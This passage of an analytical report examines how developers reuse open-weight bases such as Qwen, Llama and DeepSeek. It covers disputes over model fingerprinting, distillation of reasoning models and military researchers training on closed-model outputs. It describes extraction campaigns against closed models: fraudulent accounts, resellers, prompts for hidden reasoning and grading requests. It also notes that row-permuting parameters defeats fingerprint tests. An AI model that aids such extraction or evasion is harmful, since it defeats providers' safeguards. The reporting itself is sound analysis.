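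However, a developer can defeat this test by reordering the rows of one matrix and making the matching change in the next. The model still gives the same answers, but its parameters no longer line up with the original model's. *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models* (2026) cites several methods designed to handle such changes, including HuRef, which uses quantities that reordering does not affect, and REEF, which compares the models' internal activity as they process the same text. Long retraining can still weaken the evidence, and none of these methods works on a closed model whose parameters outsiders cannot see.

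### The dispute over Pangu

In July 2025 an anonymous group called HonestAGI accused Huawei of basing its model Pangu Pro MoE on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Pangu is a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many smaller networks called experts and uses only a few of them for each token. A developer can make such a model by upcycling, which means copying parts of an ordinary model to form the experts and then continuing the training.

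*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (HonestAGI, 2025) compares two models by measuring how widely the parameters of the attention mechanism (the part that relates words to one another) are spread around their average in each layer. It then calculates how strongly these measurements correlate between the two models, from the first layer to the last. Shuffling a layer's parameters does not affect the result, because the spread of a set of numbers does not depend on their order.

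The group tried the test on models with known origins. Two reasoning models that other developers had fine-tuned from a Qwen model had almost the same curve as their base. So did a mixture-of-experts model that Alibaba had upcycled from a smaller Qwen, the closest parallel to what Huawei allegedly did. zhangxinyue (2025) reported on the Chinese technology site TMTPost that Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B had a correlation of 0.927.

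That correlation is high, but the test reduces billions of parameters to a few dozen numbers, so unrelated models can also look alike. Most pairs of the twelve models the group compared had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7. Twelve models are also too few to show how often two independent models would reach 0.9 by chance, especially if their developers used similar designs and training settings.

HonestAGI's other evidence was a notice in Huawei's published code that read "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group". The notice shows that Huawei used some of Alibaba's code, which Huawei does not dispute. Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* reports that Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab said it had used other open-source code in line with the usual standards. But the lab denied that it had continued training another company's model, according to Reuters' *Huawei's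 AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). The Decoder adds that Huawei said it had trained Pangu from scratch, and that the accusation later disappeared from GitHub, where HonestAGI had posted it.

The evidence justifies a closer look at Pangu, but it does not prove that Huawei started from Qwen. The answer matters partly because Huawei calls Pangu Pro MoE the first large model built entirely on its Ascend chips. If Huawei did the pretraining itself, the model shows that Chinese chips can handle the most demanding stage of development, but it shows much less if Huawei started from Qwen's parameters.

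### What a complete base is worth

The value of released parameters is easier to see in projects outside military and frontier programs. In March 2026 the Japanese internet company Rakuten launched Rakuten AI 3.0 as Japan's largest model, with some funding from Geniac, a national AI program. People who inspected its configuration files concluded that Rakuten had built it on DeepSeek V3, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. The files show only that the designs match, but it is hard to see why Rakuten would copy the design and repeat all of the pretraining when DeepSeek's finished parameters were free.

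DeepSeek pretrained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, as the company writes in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) puts the training at 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips, worth about $5 million to $6 million. A company with 1,000 of these chips would need almost four months to repeat the training, and one with 100 chips would need more than three years. A company without DeepSeek's experience would probably have to spend much more to get a comparable result.

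V3's pretraining text was mostly Chinese and English, so Rakuten needed more Japanese data and further training to make a good Japanese model. This is much less work than building the whole model, and a Japanese company has an advantage in doing it.

AI Singapore, a national program, pretrained the first version of its Sea-Lion model for Southeast Asian languages itself. It later switched to foreign bases, and Sea-Lion is now built on Qwen. Homeland Security Newswire also reports that the Japanese company Abeja used Qwen for a model funded by Geniac, a publicly funded program. For these Qwen-based models, both countries spent public money on adapting foreign models to local languages instead of repeating basic training that others had already done.

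In March 2026 the American company Cursor, which makes a programming tool, released a coding model called Composer 2 and soon acknowledged that it had built the model from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Lee Robinson of Cursor said that about a quarter of the computation spent on the final model went into the base model and the rest into Cursor's own training.

If that is right, Cursor used three times as much computation as went into Kimi, and pretraining an equivalent base itself would have increased its computation by only a third. For ChatBIT, the base accounted for more than 99.9 per cent of the total. Cursor had an obvious interest in stressing its own contribution, and the figure measures only computation. To produce an equally good base at its first attempt, the company would also have needed Moonshot's data and experience. But the example shows that a developer can start with somebody else's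 model and still do most of the computing itself.

### Why frontier labs rarely start from someone else's parameters

Another developer's base model is less attractive to a lab that wants to lead, because it comes with design decisions that are hard to undo. Its parameters fit only a particular number of layers, vocabulary and attention mechanism (the way the model relates words to one another). Cui and colleagues enlarged Llama's vocabulary, but then had to train the model to use the new tokens. Changing the attention mechanism or the arrangement of experts requires more retraining, and at some point it is simpler to start from scratch.

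A lab that starts from released parameters may have to abandon them when it changes its architecture. DeepSeek's second-generation model, DeepSeek-V2, came out in 2024 with 236 billion parameters, many small experts and a new attention mechanism that uses less memory. Llama's matrices would not have fit this design. DeepSeek could have saved money on its first models by continuing from Llama's parameters, but it would have had to abandon them to build DeepSeek-V2.

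A base model also carries flaws that its new owner may not be able to find. Without the pretraining data, a lab can't check whether it included the questions from popular tests, or which subjects it covered badly. These flaws matter little in a tool for sorting reports, but they matter more when a lab plans to spend tens of millions of dollars on further training.

A released base model also replaces a smaller share of the pretraining as the target model becomes more ambitious. DeepSeek V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens and uses 37 billion of its parameters for each one, so its pretraining took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10^24, operations. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission on China, lists 1.5 × 10^25 operations for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and 5 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok 4. V3's pretraining therefore equals about 22 per cent of the computation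 for Qwen3-Max and less than 1 per cent of that for Grok 4. These shares overstate what V3 could have replaced, because both newer models are larger and their developers could not simply have continued training from V3's parameters.

Labs regularly start from their own parameters, since they know how they made them. DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 on its own V3 base. Luong's table of Chinese models lists R1 as built on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3, which is true only of the smaller models that DeepSeek distilled from R1. The mistake makes a Chinese lab's best-known model look derived from an American one.

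### What the Chinese releases taught others

By 2025 other developers were learning from Chinese models as well. One example is multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced in V2. While a language model writes, it stores a set of numbers for every earlier token so that it does not have to recalculate them. These can take up a great deal of memory in a long conversation, so DeepSeek's mechanism compresses them. Moonshot used it in Kimi K2, whose design closely follows that of DeepSeek's V3, but pretrained the model itself. 01.AI had made roughly the same use of Meta's design two years earlier.

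Luong argues that Chinese labs are now central to developing the techniques that drive progress at the frontier. She credits DeepSeek with popularising large mixture-of-experts models among open releases and helping to spread step-by-step reasoning, and notes that both are now standard in leading models. DeepSeek invented neither technique, and OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 before DeepSeek released R1. OpenAI and other closed developers publish too little about their designs for anyone to tell how much they took from Chinese papers. The influence is much clearer among developers of open models.

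Luong also reports that Hugging Face hosted more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen by March 2026. These models reuse Alibaba's parameters, and many are probably minor variations or compressed copies. The count shows how many people work with Qwen, but not how many have learned to train a better model from it.

In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched 21 million articles for language models that researchers had used, not just mentioned. Among papers that relied on a single model family, Qwen's share reached 22 per cent in the first half of 2026, while Llama's fell from 12 per cent in 2025 to 8.6 per cent. Much of the change came from China. After adjusting for differences such as the field of research, Dunivin estimated that 37.1 per cent of papers with Chinese affiliations used a Chinese open-weight model, compared with 9.2 per cent of those with no visible link to China.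 Another 15 per cent of the papers with Chinese affiliations used other open-weight models, so nearly half relied on closed ones.

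## Reasoning models distilled onto Llama and Qwen

In January 2025 DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 and six smaller models, including DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B. Only the smaller models are based on Llama and Qwen, so the common claim that DeepSeek built R1 itself on Llama is wrong.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

A reasoning model writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. DeepSeek taught V3's base model to do this by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and the training makes the successful ones more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* describes the method. The engineers collected tens of thousands of problems in mathematics, programming, science and logic whose answers a program can check. For each problem the model wrote 16 answers, and each answer earned a reward of 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. (Another reward, for keeping to the required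 format, is left out here.) The software then calculated an "advantage" for each answer:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Here r is the answer's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are those of all 16 rewards. If 4 of the 16 answers are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The software adjusts the parameters to make answers like the right ones more likely and answers like the wrong ones less likely. Nobody has to show the model how to solve the problem. But if all 16 answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

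DeepSeek called the result R1-Zero. Training raised its score on AIME 2024 from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. AIME is an American mathematics contest for strong school students, with 30 problems a year whose answers are whole numbers. The model's answers also grew longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as frequent.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed Chinese with English, so DeepSeek went back to the V3 base to make R1. It fine-tuned the base on a few thousand readable solutions, most of them rewritten from R1-Zero's. This version scored only 59.0 on AIME, and more reinforcement learning raised the score to 74.0. DeepSeek then used the improved model to produce about 600,000 reasoning examples, keeping only correct answers, and added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other tasks. It fine-tuned the base on all 800,000 examples, then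 ran another round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpful and harmless answers. R1 scored 79.8 on AIME.

DeepSeek says that training R1-Zero, generating the examples and training R1 took 147,000 chip-hours in total, about a twentieth of what V3 had taken. The total was this low only because DeepSeek already had a strong base model.

DeepSeek used Qwen as a test model while developing R1. Its engineers first tried reinforcement learning on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, which repeated themselves and hardly improved. The method worked on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and on DeepSeek's own larger models. Having an open-weight model probably saved DeepSeek some time in testing the idea, even though R1 contains none of Qwen's parameters.

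### The six smaller models

DeepSeek made the smaller models by fine-tuning six existing ones on the same 800,000 examples, with two or three passes through the data and no reinforcement learning at this stage. The table lists the scores DeepSeek reported, in per cent. GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 difficult science questions, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

| Starting model | Developer | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
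|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Alibaba | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Alibaba | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Meta | 50.4 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Alibaba | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Alibaba | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Meta | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (R1 itself) | DeepSeek | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

In the release, a Chinese teacher model improved six open models, two of them American. On AIME, the larger Llama did slightly worse than a Qwen model less than half its size, and the smaller Llama trailed the 7-billion-parameter Qwen by five points. The mathematics comparison favours Qwen because Alibaba had given that 7-billion-parameter base model extra mathematical training. The larger Llama scored highest of the six in science and was level with the 32-billion-parameter Qwen in programming.

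These models appeal to a military contractor mainly because they are small. At 8 bits per parameter, the distilled Qwen-32B takes up about 32 gigabytes, so it fits on a single 64-gigabyte chip, while R1 needs at least 11 such chips. The distilled model still gets most of R1's score in mathematics.

### What the teacher and the base each supplied

DeepSeek also tested whether the Qwen base could have learned to reason as well without R1's examples. It trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base by reinforcement learning alone, for more than 10,000 steps. That model scored 47.0 on AIME 2024, while the distilled model with the same base scored 72.6. The distilled model also led by 17 points in programming and 7 in science.

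The same examples brought the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen to only 28.9, so how much a student gains from a teacher depends on what its base can already do. The larger model's score therefore can't be split into 47 points from the base and 26 from the teacher. The comparison also covers a single run with one training recipe, and a better recipe might have narrowed the gap.

Fine-tuning took far less computation than pretraining. The 800,000 examples contain about 4.3 billion tokens, while Alibaba pretrained Qwen2.5 on up to 18 trillion. Three passes through the examples took about 1/1,400 of the computation used to pretrain the base model. By a rough estimate, fine-tuning the 32-billion-parameter model took under 2,000 hours of chip time, or less than $4,000 at the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumes. Producing the examples took another 5,000 hours. Neither figure includes the work of building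 R1, which had to come first.

A project with an open-weight base model and a good teacher model can therefore get a strong reasoning model with very little compute. A project with only the base model needs much more compute for reinforcement learning and may still end up with a weaker model. Anyone could have both from January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1's weights under the permissive MIT licence. Neither had to be American, since R1 is Chinese and four of the six base models DeepSeek used were Alibaba's.

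### s1, Sky-T1 and what their costs leave out

Outside researchers soon found that a good open base model needed far fewer examples. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) started from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 questions, with reasoning and answers from one of Google's closed Gemini models. The model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 26.7 to 50.0, slightly above what DeepSeek had achieved with 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning.

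A technique called budget forcing raised the score further, to 56.7. When the model is about to end its reasoning, the software blocks the end signal and adds the word "Wait", and the model often goes back and finds a mistake. The test has only 30 problems, so the improvement is two more correct answers.

The training took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or about 7 hours of chip time, which would cost about $14 at $2 an hour. But Muennighoff and colleagues first did a great deal of work on the training data. They gathered 59,029 questions and had Gemini answer every one. They threw out badly formatted questions, had two Qwen models attempt the rest, and used another closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to grade the attempts. They then removed questions that either Qwen model could solve, judging them too easy, which left 24,496. From these they chose 1,000, spread over 50 subjects and weighted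 towards questions that had needed long reasoning.

When the team chose 1,000 examples at random, or only by length or variety, the AIME score fell by about 30 per cent on average. Training on all 59,000 was hardly better than training on the chosen 1,000. The $14 does not cover the queries to Gemini and Claude, the failed selections, the researchers' time, or the development of the teacher and base models. Someone who repeats the experiment today avoids most of these costs because the team published its examples.

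Sky-T1 is a similar model whose developers used 17,000 examples from QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model from Alibaba. Any price for the training run alone likewise excludes Alibaba's work on the teacher and the base. In Muennighoff and colleagues' comparison Sky-T1 scored 43.3 on AIME, below s1 despite its larger training set. The company Bespoke Labs did better with 17,000 examples from R1:

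| Student, with 32 billion parameters | Teacher | Examples | Student's AIME 2024 score | Teacher's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky-T1 | QwQ-32B-Preview | 17,000 | 43.3 | 50.0 |
| s1, without budget forcing | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1,000 | 50.0 | 60.0 |
| Bespoke-32B | R1 | 17,000 | 63.3 | 79.8 |
| DeepSeek's distilled Qwen | R1 | 800,000 | 72.6 | 79.8 |

All four students scored below their teachers. Of the two R1 students, the one trained on 47 times as many examples scored about 9 points higher, which suggests that more examples help, but with diminishing returns.

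According to the survey *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), the s1 team later did the same kind of training with R1's reasoning instead of Gemini's. The new version was better. Within weeks of R1's release, an open Chinese model could therefore replace a closed American one as the teacher.

### K2 Think

In September 2025 the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi presented K2 Think, a reasoning system with 32 billion parameters. *K2-Think* (Cheng, Fan et al., 2025) reports that the system matches or beats much larger models in mathematics, including OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open model and DeepSeek's V3.1. The team built it on the Qwen2.5-32B base model, chosen partly because Alibaba had not tuned it for reasoning.

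The team fine-tuned the Qwen base on AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled, a public set of reasoning examples that another group had collected from a different reasoning model. This alone brought the AIME 2024 score to about 79, with most of the improvement in the first third of training. A 32-billion-parameter model had thus matched the far larger R1 within eight months. Reinforcement learning on nearly 92,000 checkable problems then added only about 5 points. The same reinforcement learning applied directly to the Qwen base raised the score by nearly 40 points, but it stayed well below the fine-tuned model's score.

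In the finished system, one language model writes a plan for each question, K2 Think produces three answers, and another model picks the best. Comparing this system with a single model that answers once is a little unfair, since the planning and selection steps would probably improve the competitor too. The university's advertised speed of about 2,000 tokens a second comes from specialized chips made by the American company Cerebras.

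The developers reported the scores themselves. Even if the scores are accurate, they show that the university could do excellent post-training, not that it could produce the base model or the reasoning examples. Cheng and colleagues describe K2 Think as a way to work out a recipe for the university's in-house models, and that knowledge may be worth more to the Emirates than the model itself.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

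If reinforcement learning only makes a model better at using what it has already learned, a program without a strong base model cannot compensate with more reinforcement learning. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested that premise by giving models many attempts at each problem. It measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model that solves a problem 2 per cent of the time will usually fail on a single attempt, but has a 99 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 256. Pass@1 therefore measures how reliably a model solves problems, while pass@256 roughly measures which ones it can solve at all.

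Yue and colleagues compared Qwen and Llama models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, the original version of a 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9 per cent more of the problems within 128 attempts than the trained version did. The original models could also solve nearly every AIME problem that their trained versions could. Training made good answers more frequent but also made the models try fewer different approaches.

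The base models do not seem to have been just guessing, although a lucky guess is possible on AIME, where every answer is a whole number below 1,000. The researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. Of the 25 hard problems that the base model had solved on an easier test, 24 had at least one answer with sound reasoning, as did 5 of 6 on AIME. Programming problems, where guessing almost never works, showed the same pattern.

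DeepSeek's distilled Qwen-7B, by contrast, solved more problems than its base however many attempts each was given, so R1's examples had apparently taught it something new. Cheng and colleagues found the same with K2 Think, which after fine-tuning could solve about 93 per cent of the AIME 2024 problems within 128 attempts, while its Qwen base stayed well below that.

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) supports part of this conclusion with controlled experiments. In one of them, a model first fine-tuned towards a target behaviour reached 100 per cent after reinforcement learning. The unmodified base model stayed at zero because it never produced the behaviour, so there was nothing to reward. On another task, the base model did learn when it received more frequent, detailed rewards, so better feedback can sometimes solve the problem.

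*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) explains the limit with the formula for the advantage. A model most needs to learn from the hardest problems, but if all its attempts at a problem fail, every advantage is zero and it learns nothing from that problem. The paper's method finds problems at the edge of a model's ability and fine-tunes the model on a teacher's solutions to about 20 of them before each of three rounds of reinforcement learning. Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, this method raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by an average of 0.5.

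This partly answers Yue and colleagues and partly confirms their findings, because the new ability seems to depend on the teacher's solutions. Cai and colleagues also cite more optimistic studies, which found gains when they judged the reasoning as well as the final answer, or when the training was longer and more carefully controlled. Most of the evidence on both sides comes from models with at most 32 billion parameters, so it does not settle what a frontier lab can achieve with far more reinforcement learning on a much larger base, a question Yue and colleagues leave open.

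Even if reinforcement learning adds no new ability, it can be very useful for work that can't be checked automatically. A programmer with good automatic tests can run a base model 256 times and keep an answer that passes, but an intelligence officer has no such test for a report and needs the model to be right the first time.

### Why Qwen bases respond better than Llama

The same training can have very different effects on different base models. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, trained two 3-billion-parameter models, one Qwen and one Llama, to play Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models played poorly at first. After identical reinforcement learning, Qwen solved about 60 per cent of the puzzles and Llama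 30.

The researchers found that, even before reinforcement learning, Qwen checked its results and abandoned approaches that failed, while Llama rarely did either. When they fine-tuned Llama on examples of these habits written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and repeated the reinforcement learning, it matched or outperformed Qwen. The examples worked even when their answers were wrong, but examples with meaningless filler of the same length did not help. Llama also caught up when it was given more pretraining, before reinforcement learning, on mathematical web pages chosen to contain these habits.

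*OctoThinker* (2025) reports a similar contrast between the same two models in mathematics. During reinforcement learning, Qwen's correct answers grew steadily longer, while Llama began repeating itself until it reached the length limit. The paper attributes the difference to pretraining, whose details neither company has published in full.

Qwen's strong math results may partly reflect memorized test questions. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports an experiment that trained models with random rewards, from which they could learn nothing. A Qwen math model still improved markedly on MATH-500, a popular test, while a Llama model did not improve or got worse. The paper concludes that Qwen had probably seen the test questions in pretraining and that much of the gain came from getting used to the answer format. Results on older tests may therefore exaggerate what training adds to a Qwen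 base. But memorization cannot explain all of Qwen's performance, because K2 Think, a fine-tuned Qwen model, scored about 72 on the 2025 AIME problems, which did not exist when Alibaba released its base.

These findings help to explain how 1,000 examples can be enough. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) takes the s1 result as a sign that the ability to reason was latent in the pretrained weights. Only 53.6 per cent of the answers in s1's 1,000 examples were correct, which fits this view. The examples could hardly have taught the model much mathematics, but they could show it how to work through a problem and check the result. Models trained on R1's examples scored much higher, which suggests that a larger and better set teaches more than these habits.

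The choice of base model therefore matters less than the Countdown scores suggest. A laboratory with only Llama would start at a disadvantage, but it could make up much of the difference by training on a modest number of suitable examples.

### Weaker gains outside mathematics and code

Mathematics and code account for about three-quarters of DeepSeek's 800,000 examples and, because these answers are long, 92 per cent of the tokens. The distilled models' abilities are similarly uneven. The smallest distilled Qwen scored 28.9 on the AIME mathematics test, three times the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o, then a leading general model. On GPQA's science questions it scored 33.8 against GPT-4o's 49.9, where guessing would get about 25. In programming, its score was half of GPT-4o's.

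*How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) examined Qwen3 models trained on mathematics. Their gains carried over only weakly to tasks that need little reasoning. Fine-tuning on a teacher model's examples, the method used to make the distilled models, had more uneven effects than reinforcement learning and made some skills worse.

Longer thinking also does little for questions of fact, because a model cannot deduce the name of a foreign commander. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) tested 14 reasoning models, including some of DeepSeek's distilled ones, and reached the same conclusion. A unit that wants reliable answers about foreign laboratories and weapons, which was the purpose of ChatBIT, would gain less from a distilled model than the AIME scores suggest, and would still have to connect the model to its own documents. Units could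 gain more when writing software or planning supply routes, since those tasks resemble the training problems and a program can check many of the answers.

By 2026 small open models commonly came with reasoning built in, so users no longer had to add it themselves. The South Korean company LG, for instance, trained EXAONE 4.0 to switch between quick answers and step-by-step reasoning, in versions with 32 billion and 1.2 billion parameters. One of Cai and colleagues' starting points was an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that DeepSeek had distilled from a later version of R1.

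It is harder to say how far small reasoning models trail the largest ones in late 2026, because studies like these use small models to compare training methods, not to rank them against new releases. The small models are probably much further behind on long practical tasks than in contest mathematics. In the November test, even DeepSeek's open V4.1 Flash completed less than half as many office and security tasks as the leading closed model.

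## Training on the outputs of closed models

A company that keeps its model's weights secret still sends the model's answers to every customer, who can use them to train another model. If a Chinese model improved by learning from Claude or GPT-4, that improvement did not come from open releases, because Anthropic and OpenAI never published those models' weights. But the model trained on the answers is often an open-weight one, so it is easy to confuse what the answers contributed with what the open weights contributed.

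### How answers become training data

In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described how they had distilled a closed model into an open-weight one. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's closed reasoning model o1, translated them with the cheaper GPT-4o mini, and used the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. The case appears in NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, a copy of a November 2026 Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents.

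In this project, the team started with the parameters of Alibaba's Qwen and trained the model on answers from OpenAI. The team can run the resulting model without contacting OpenAI again. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that this is what attracts developers who are short of computing power, because they can reuse the result of one expensive query.

The two routes can also be used in sequence. In April 2025 Alibaba researchers described how they had GPT-4 and GPT-4o write training material in languages other than Chinese, then refined and scored the material and used it to train smaller Qwen models. If Alibaba released models trained this way, everyone who downloaded them also benefited a little from GPT-4's output.

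Answers carry less information than weights do. A language model writes one token at a time, and at each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. Suppose a teacher gives "tank" 60 per cent, "vehicle" 30 and "truck" 10, and then writes "tank". An engineer who has the teacher's weights can read all three numbers and train the student to match them by minimising

L = −[0.6 log q(tank) + 0.3 log q(vehicle) + 0.1 log q(truck)]

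where q is the probability that the student gives each word. A closed service usually returns only the word it wrote, so the engineer has to minimise

L = −log q(tank)

If the engineer asks the same question many times, "vehicle" will appear in about three answers out of ten, and the student can learn the same preferences, though this takes many more queries. But the written answers are good enough for most purposes. DeepSeek had R1's weights and still trained its smaller models only on text R1 generated.

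### What military researchers took from American models

At the end of July 2026, Reuters published a review of more than 80 Chinese academic papers and patents, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026). Cheung had analysed over 60 of the papers for the Jamestown Foundation, as described in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026), and Reuters added about two dozen military-linked cases.

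The clearest military case comes from PLA Unit 96941, whose researchers wanted a tool that writes short summaries of what software code does. According to NDTV's *Chinese Researchers Used OpenAI, Anthropic Models To Train Domestic AI*, which carries the full Reuters text, they considered outside models unsuitable for classified material. They therefore had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise code and used the summaries to train a domestic model designed to run entirely inside military networks.

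Reuters also reports that the unit used GPT-3.5 to process sensitive military source code, which is hard to reconcile with that precaution. The team more likely sent OpenAI harmless code and kept the secret code for the local model. The unit's role is also uncertain. Reuters describes it as an intelligence and cyber-warfare unit in Beijing. Cheung thinks it may belong to the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles, because that force's unit numbers begin with 96.

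The researchers found no significant differences between the two models' summaries in accuracy, completeness or concision. The result is plausible for such a narrow task, though a small test can easily miss a real difference. GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, and when the paper came out in 2025, the unit could have downloaded much better Chinese models and run them on its own network. OpenAI's model probably helped the unit earlier, but by then it was no longer hard to replace.

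Researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, used Claude 3 Haiku, a small and cheap Anthropic model, to write artificial training data for a text classifier, which only sorts texts into categories. They proposed using it to monitor social media and moderate content, which is more surveillance and censorship than defence. Some of Cheung's references appear to have been swapped. The reference for the Claude classifier leads to a paper about attacks on military command systems, while a paper on classifying text with limited hardware is listed under watermark removal.

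Xidian University worked with a counterterrorism laboratory of the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force, on a third project. The researchers generated eight answers to each question with InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, corrected the weaker ones by hand and reported that this greatly improved their own model.

The table compares these projects with the civilian ones above.

| Researchers | Closed teacher | Student | Purpose |
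|---|---|---|---|
| PLA Unit 96941 | GPT-3.5 | Smaller domestic models, not named | Summarising code |
| North University of China | Claude 3 Haiku | Text classifier, base not named | Monitoring social media |
| Xidian University and a police laboratory | InstructGPT | Not named | Step-by-step reasoning |
| Shanghai Jiao Tong University | o1 | Qwen2.5-72B | Bilingual question answering |
| Alibaba | GPT-4 and GPT-4o | Smaller Qwen models | Languages other than Chinese |

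Neither Cheung nor Reuters names an open-weight student model in any of the three projects with military or police links. Those projects may well have used Llama or Qwen, since a small laboratory has little reason to pretrain its own model, but the two reviews contain no evidence of this. Only the civilian projects show which open model the researchers trained on a closed model's answers.

The more than 80 papers and patents also include many that have nothing to do with American models. Engineers have long used distillation to compress a large model of their own into a small one. In 2024 researchers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology shrank an image-processing model so that drones could analyse live video after losing contact with their operators. The Academy of Military Sciences similarly distilled a target-recognition model for simulated operations with drones, ships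 and unmanned submarines. Reuters names no American teacher model in either case. These projects could matter more in a war than a code summariser, but the researchers could have carried them out without OpenAI's or Anthropic's models.

Other papers in the reviews are about attacks and defences. In January 2026, for example, researchers at the Army Engineering University treated distillation as a threat to China's own models and proposed ways to protect them.

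Cheung points out that Chinese journals take one to two years to publish, so the papers describe experiments with American models from 2023 and 2024. He thinks they show the minimum the PLA can do, and newer and better work may be hidden. But the PLA's suppliers have had strong Chinese models to install since early 2025, and military researchers can also train their own models on the outputs of these without breaking any foreign company's rules. The old papers cannot show whether the PLA still needs American models for this training.

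### The accusations of February 2026

In February 2026, American companies disclosed much larger campaigns, which they blamed on commercial laboratories. Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The labs cannot buy Claude in China and allegedly reached it through resellers and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

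According to Anthropic, MiniMax and Moonshot were both interested in programming and the use of software tools, and Moonshot was also interested in data analysis, images and agents that operate a computer. DeepSeek's share was less than 1 per cent of the total, but its requests were unusual. In some, it asked Claude to write out the reasoning that could have led to a finished answer. In others, it asked Claude to grade answers against a marking scheme, so that the grades could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. Using a strong model as the grader extends R1's training method to essays, plans and other work that no program can mark.

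Two other companies made similar complaints. OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect the outputs of American models, and Google reported attempts to extract the abilities of its Gemini models, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*. As early as 2024, Microsoft had seen people thought to be connected with DeepSeek take large amounts of data from OpenAI's service.

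Anthropic says it traced the campaigns with high confidence, partly because account data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It has not published that data, so outsiders cannot verify who sent the requests. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to accuse these labs, because they give away models that compete with Claude. Similar complaints from three companies are more convincing than a complaint from one, although all three sell closed models.

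Even if the figures are all accurate, they measure the number of requests, not how much the requests improved the labs' models. Just Security, which argues for sanctions against the labs, concedes that outsiders can hardly measure how much ability a campaign transfers. Anthropic caught MiniMax before MiniMax had released the model it was training, but published no estimate of how much worse that model would have been without Claude's outputs.

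If each of MiniMax's 13 million exchanges contained 5,000 tokens, they totaled about 65 billion tokens, less than 0.5% of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek pretrained V3. Claude's answers could not have replaced pretraining for any of these labs, but they would have been plentiful for post-training, since DeepSeek's distilled models and s1 needed far fewer examples.

### The dispute over Kimi K3

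Moonshot presented Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Six days later Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that the government had information that Moonshot had developed K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable, then one of the strongest closed models. According to Hamit (2026), in *White House accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing US technology*, Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, which the United States does not let it buy, and had used more of them in Thailand. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already threatened sanctions against companies that steal American intellectual property through distillation.

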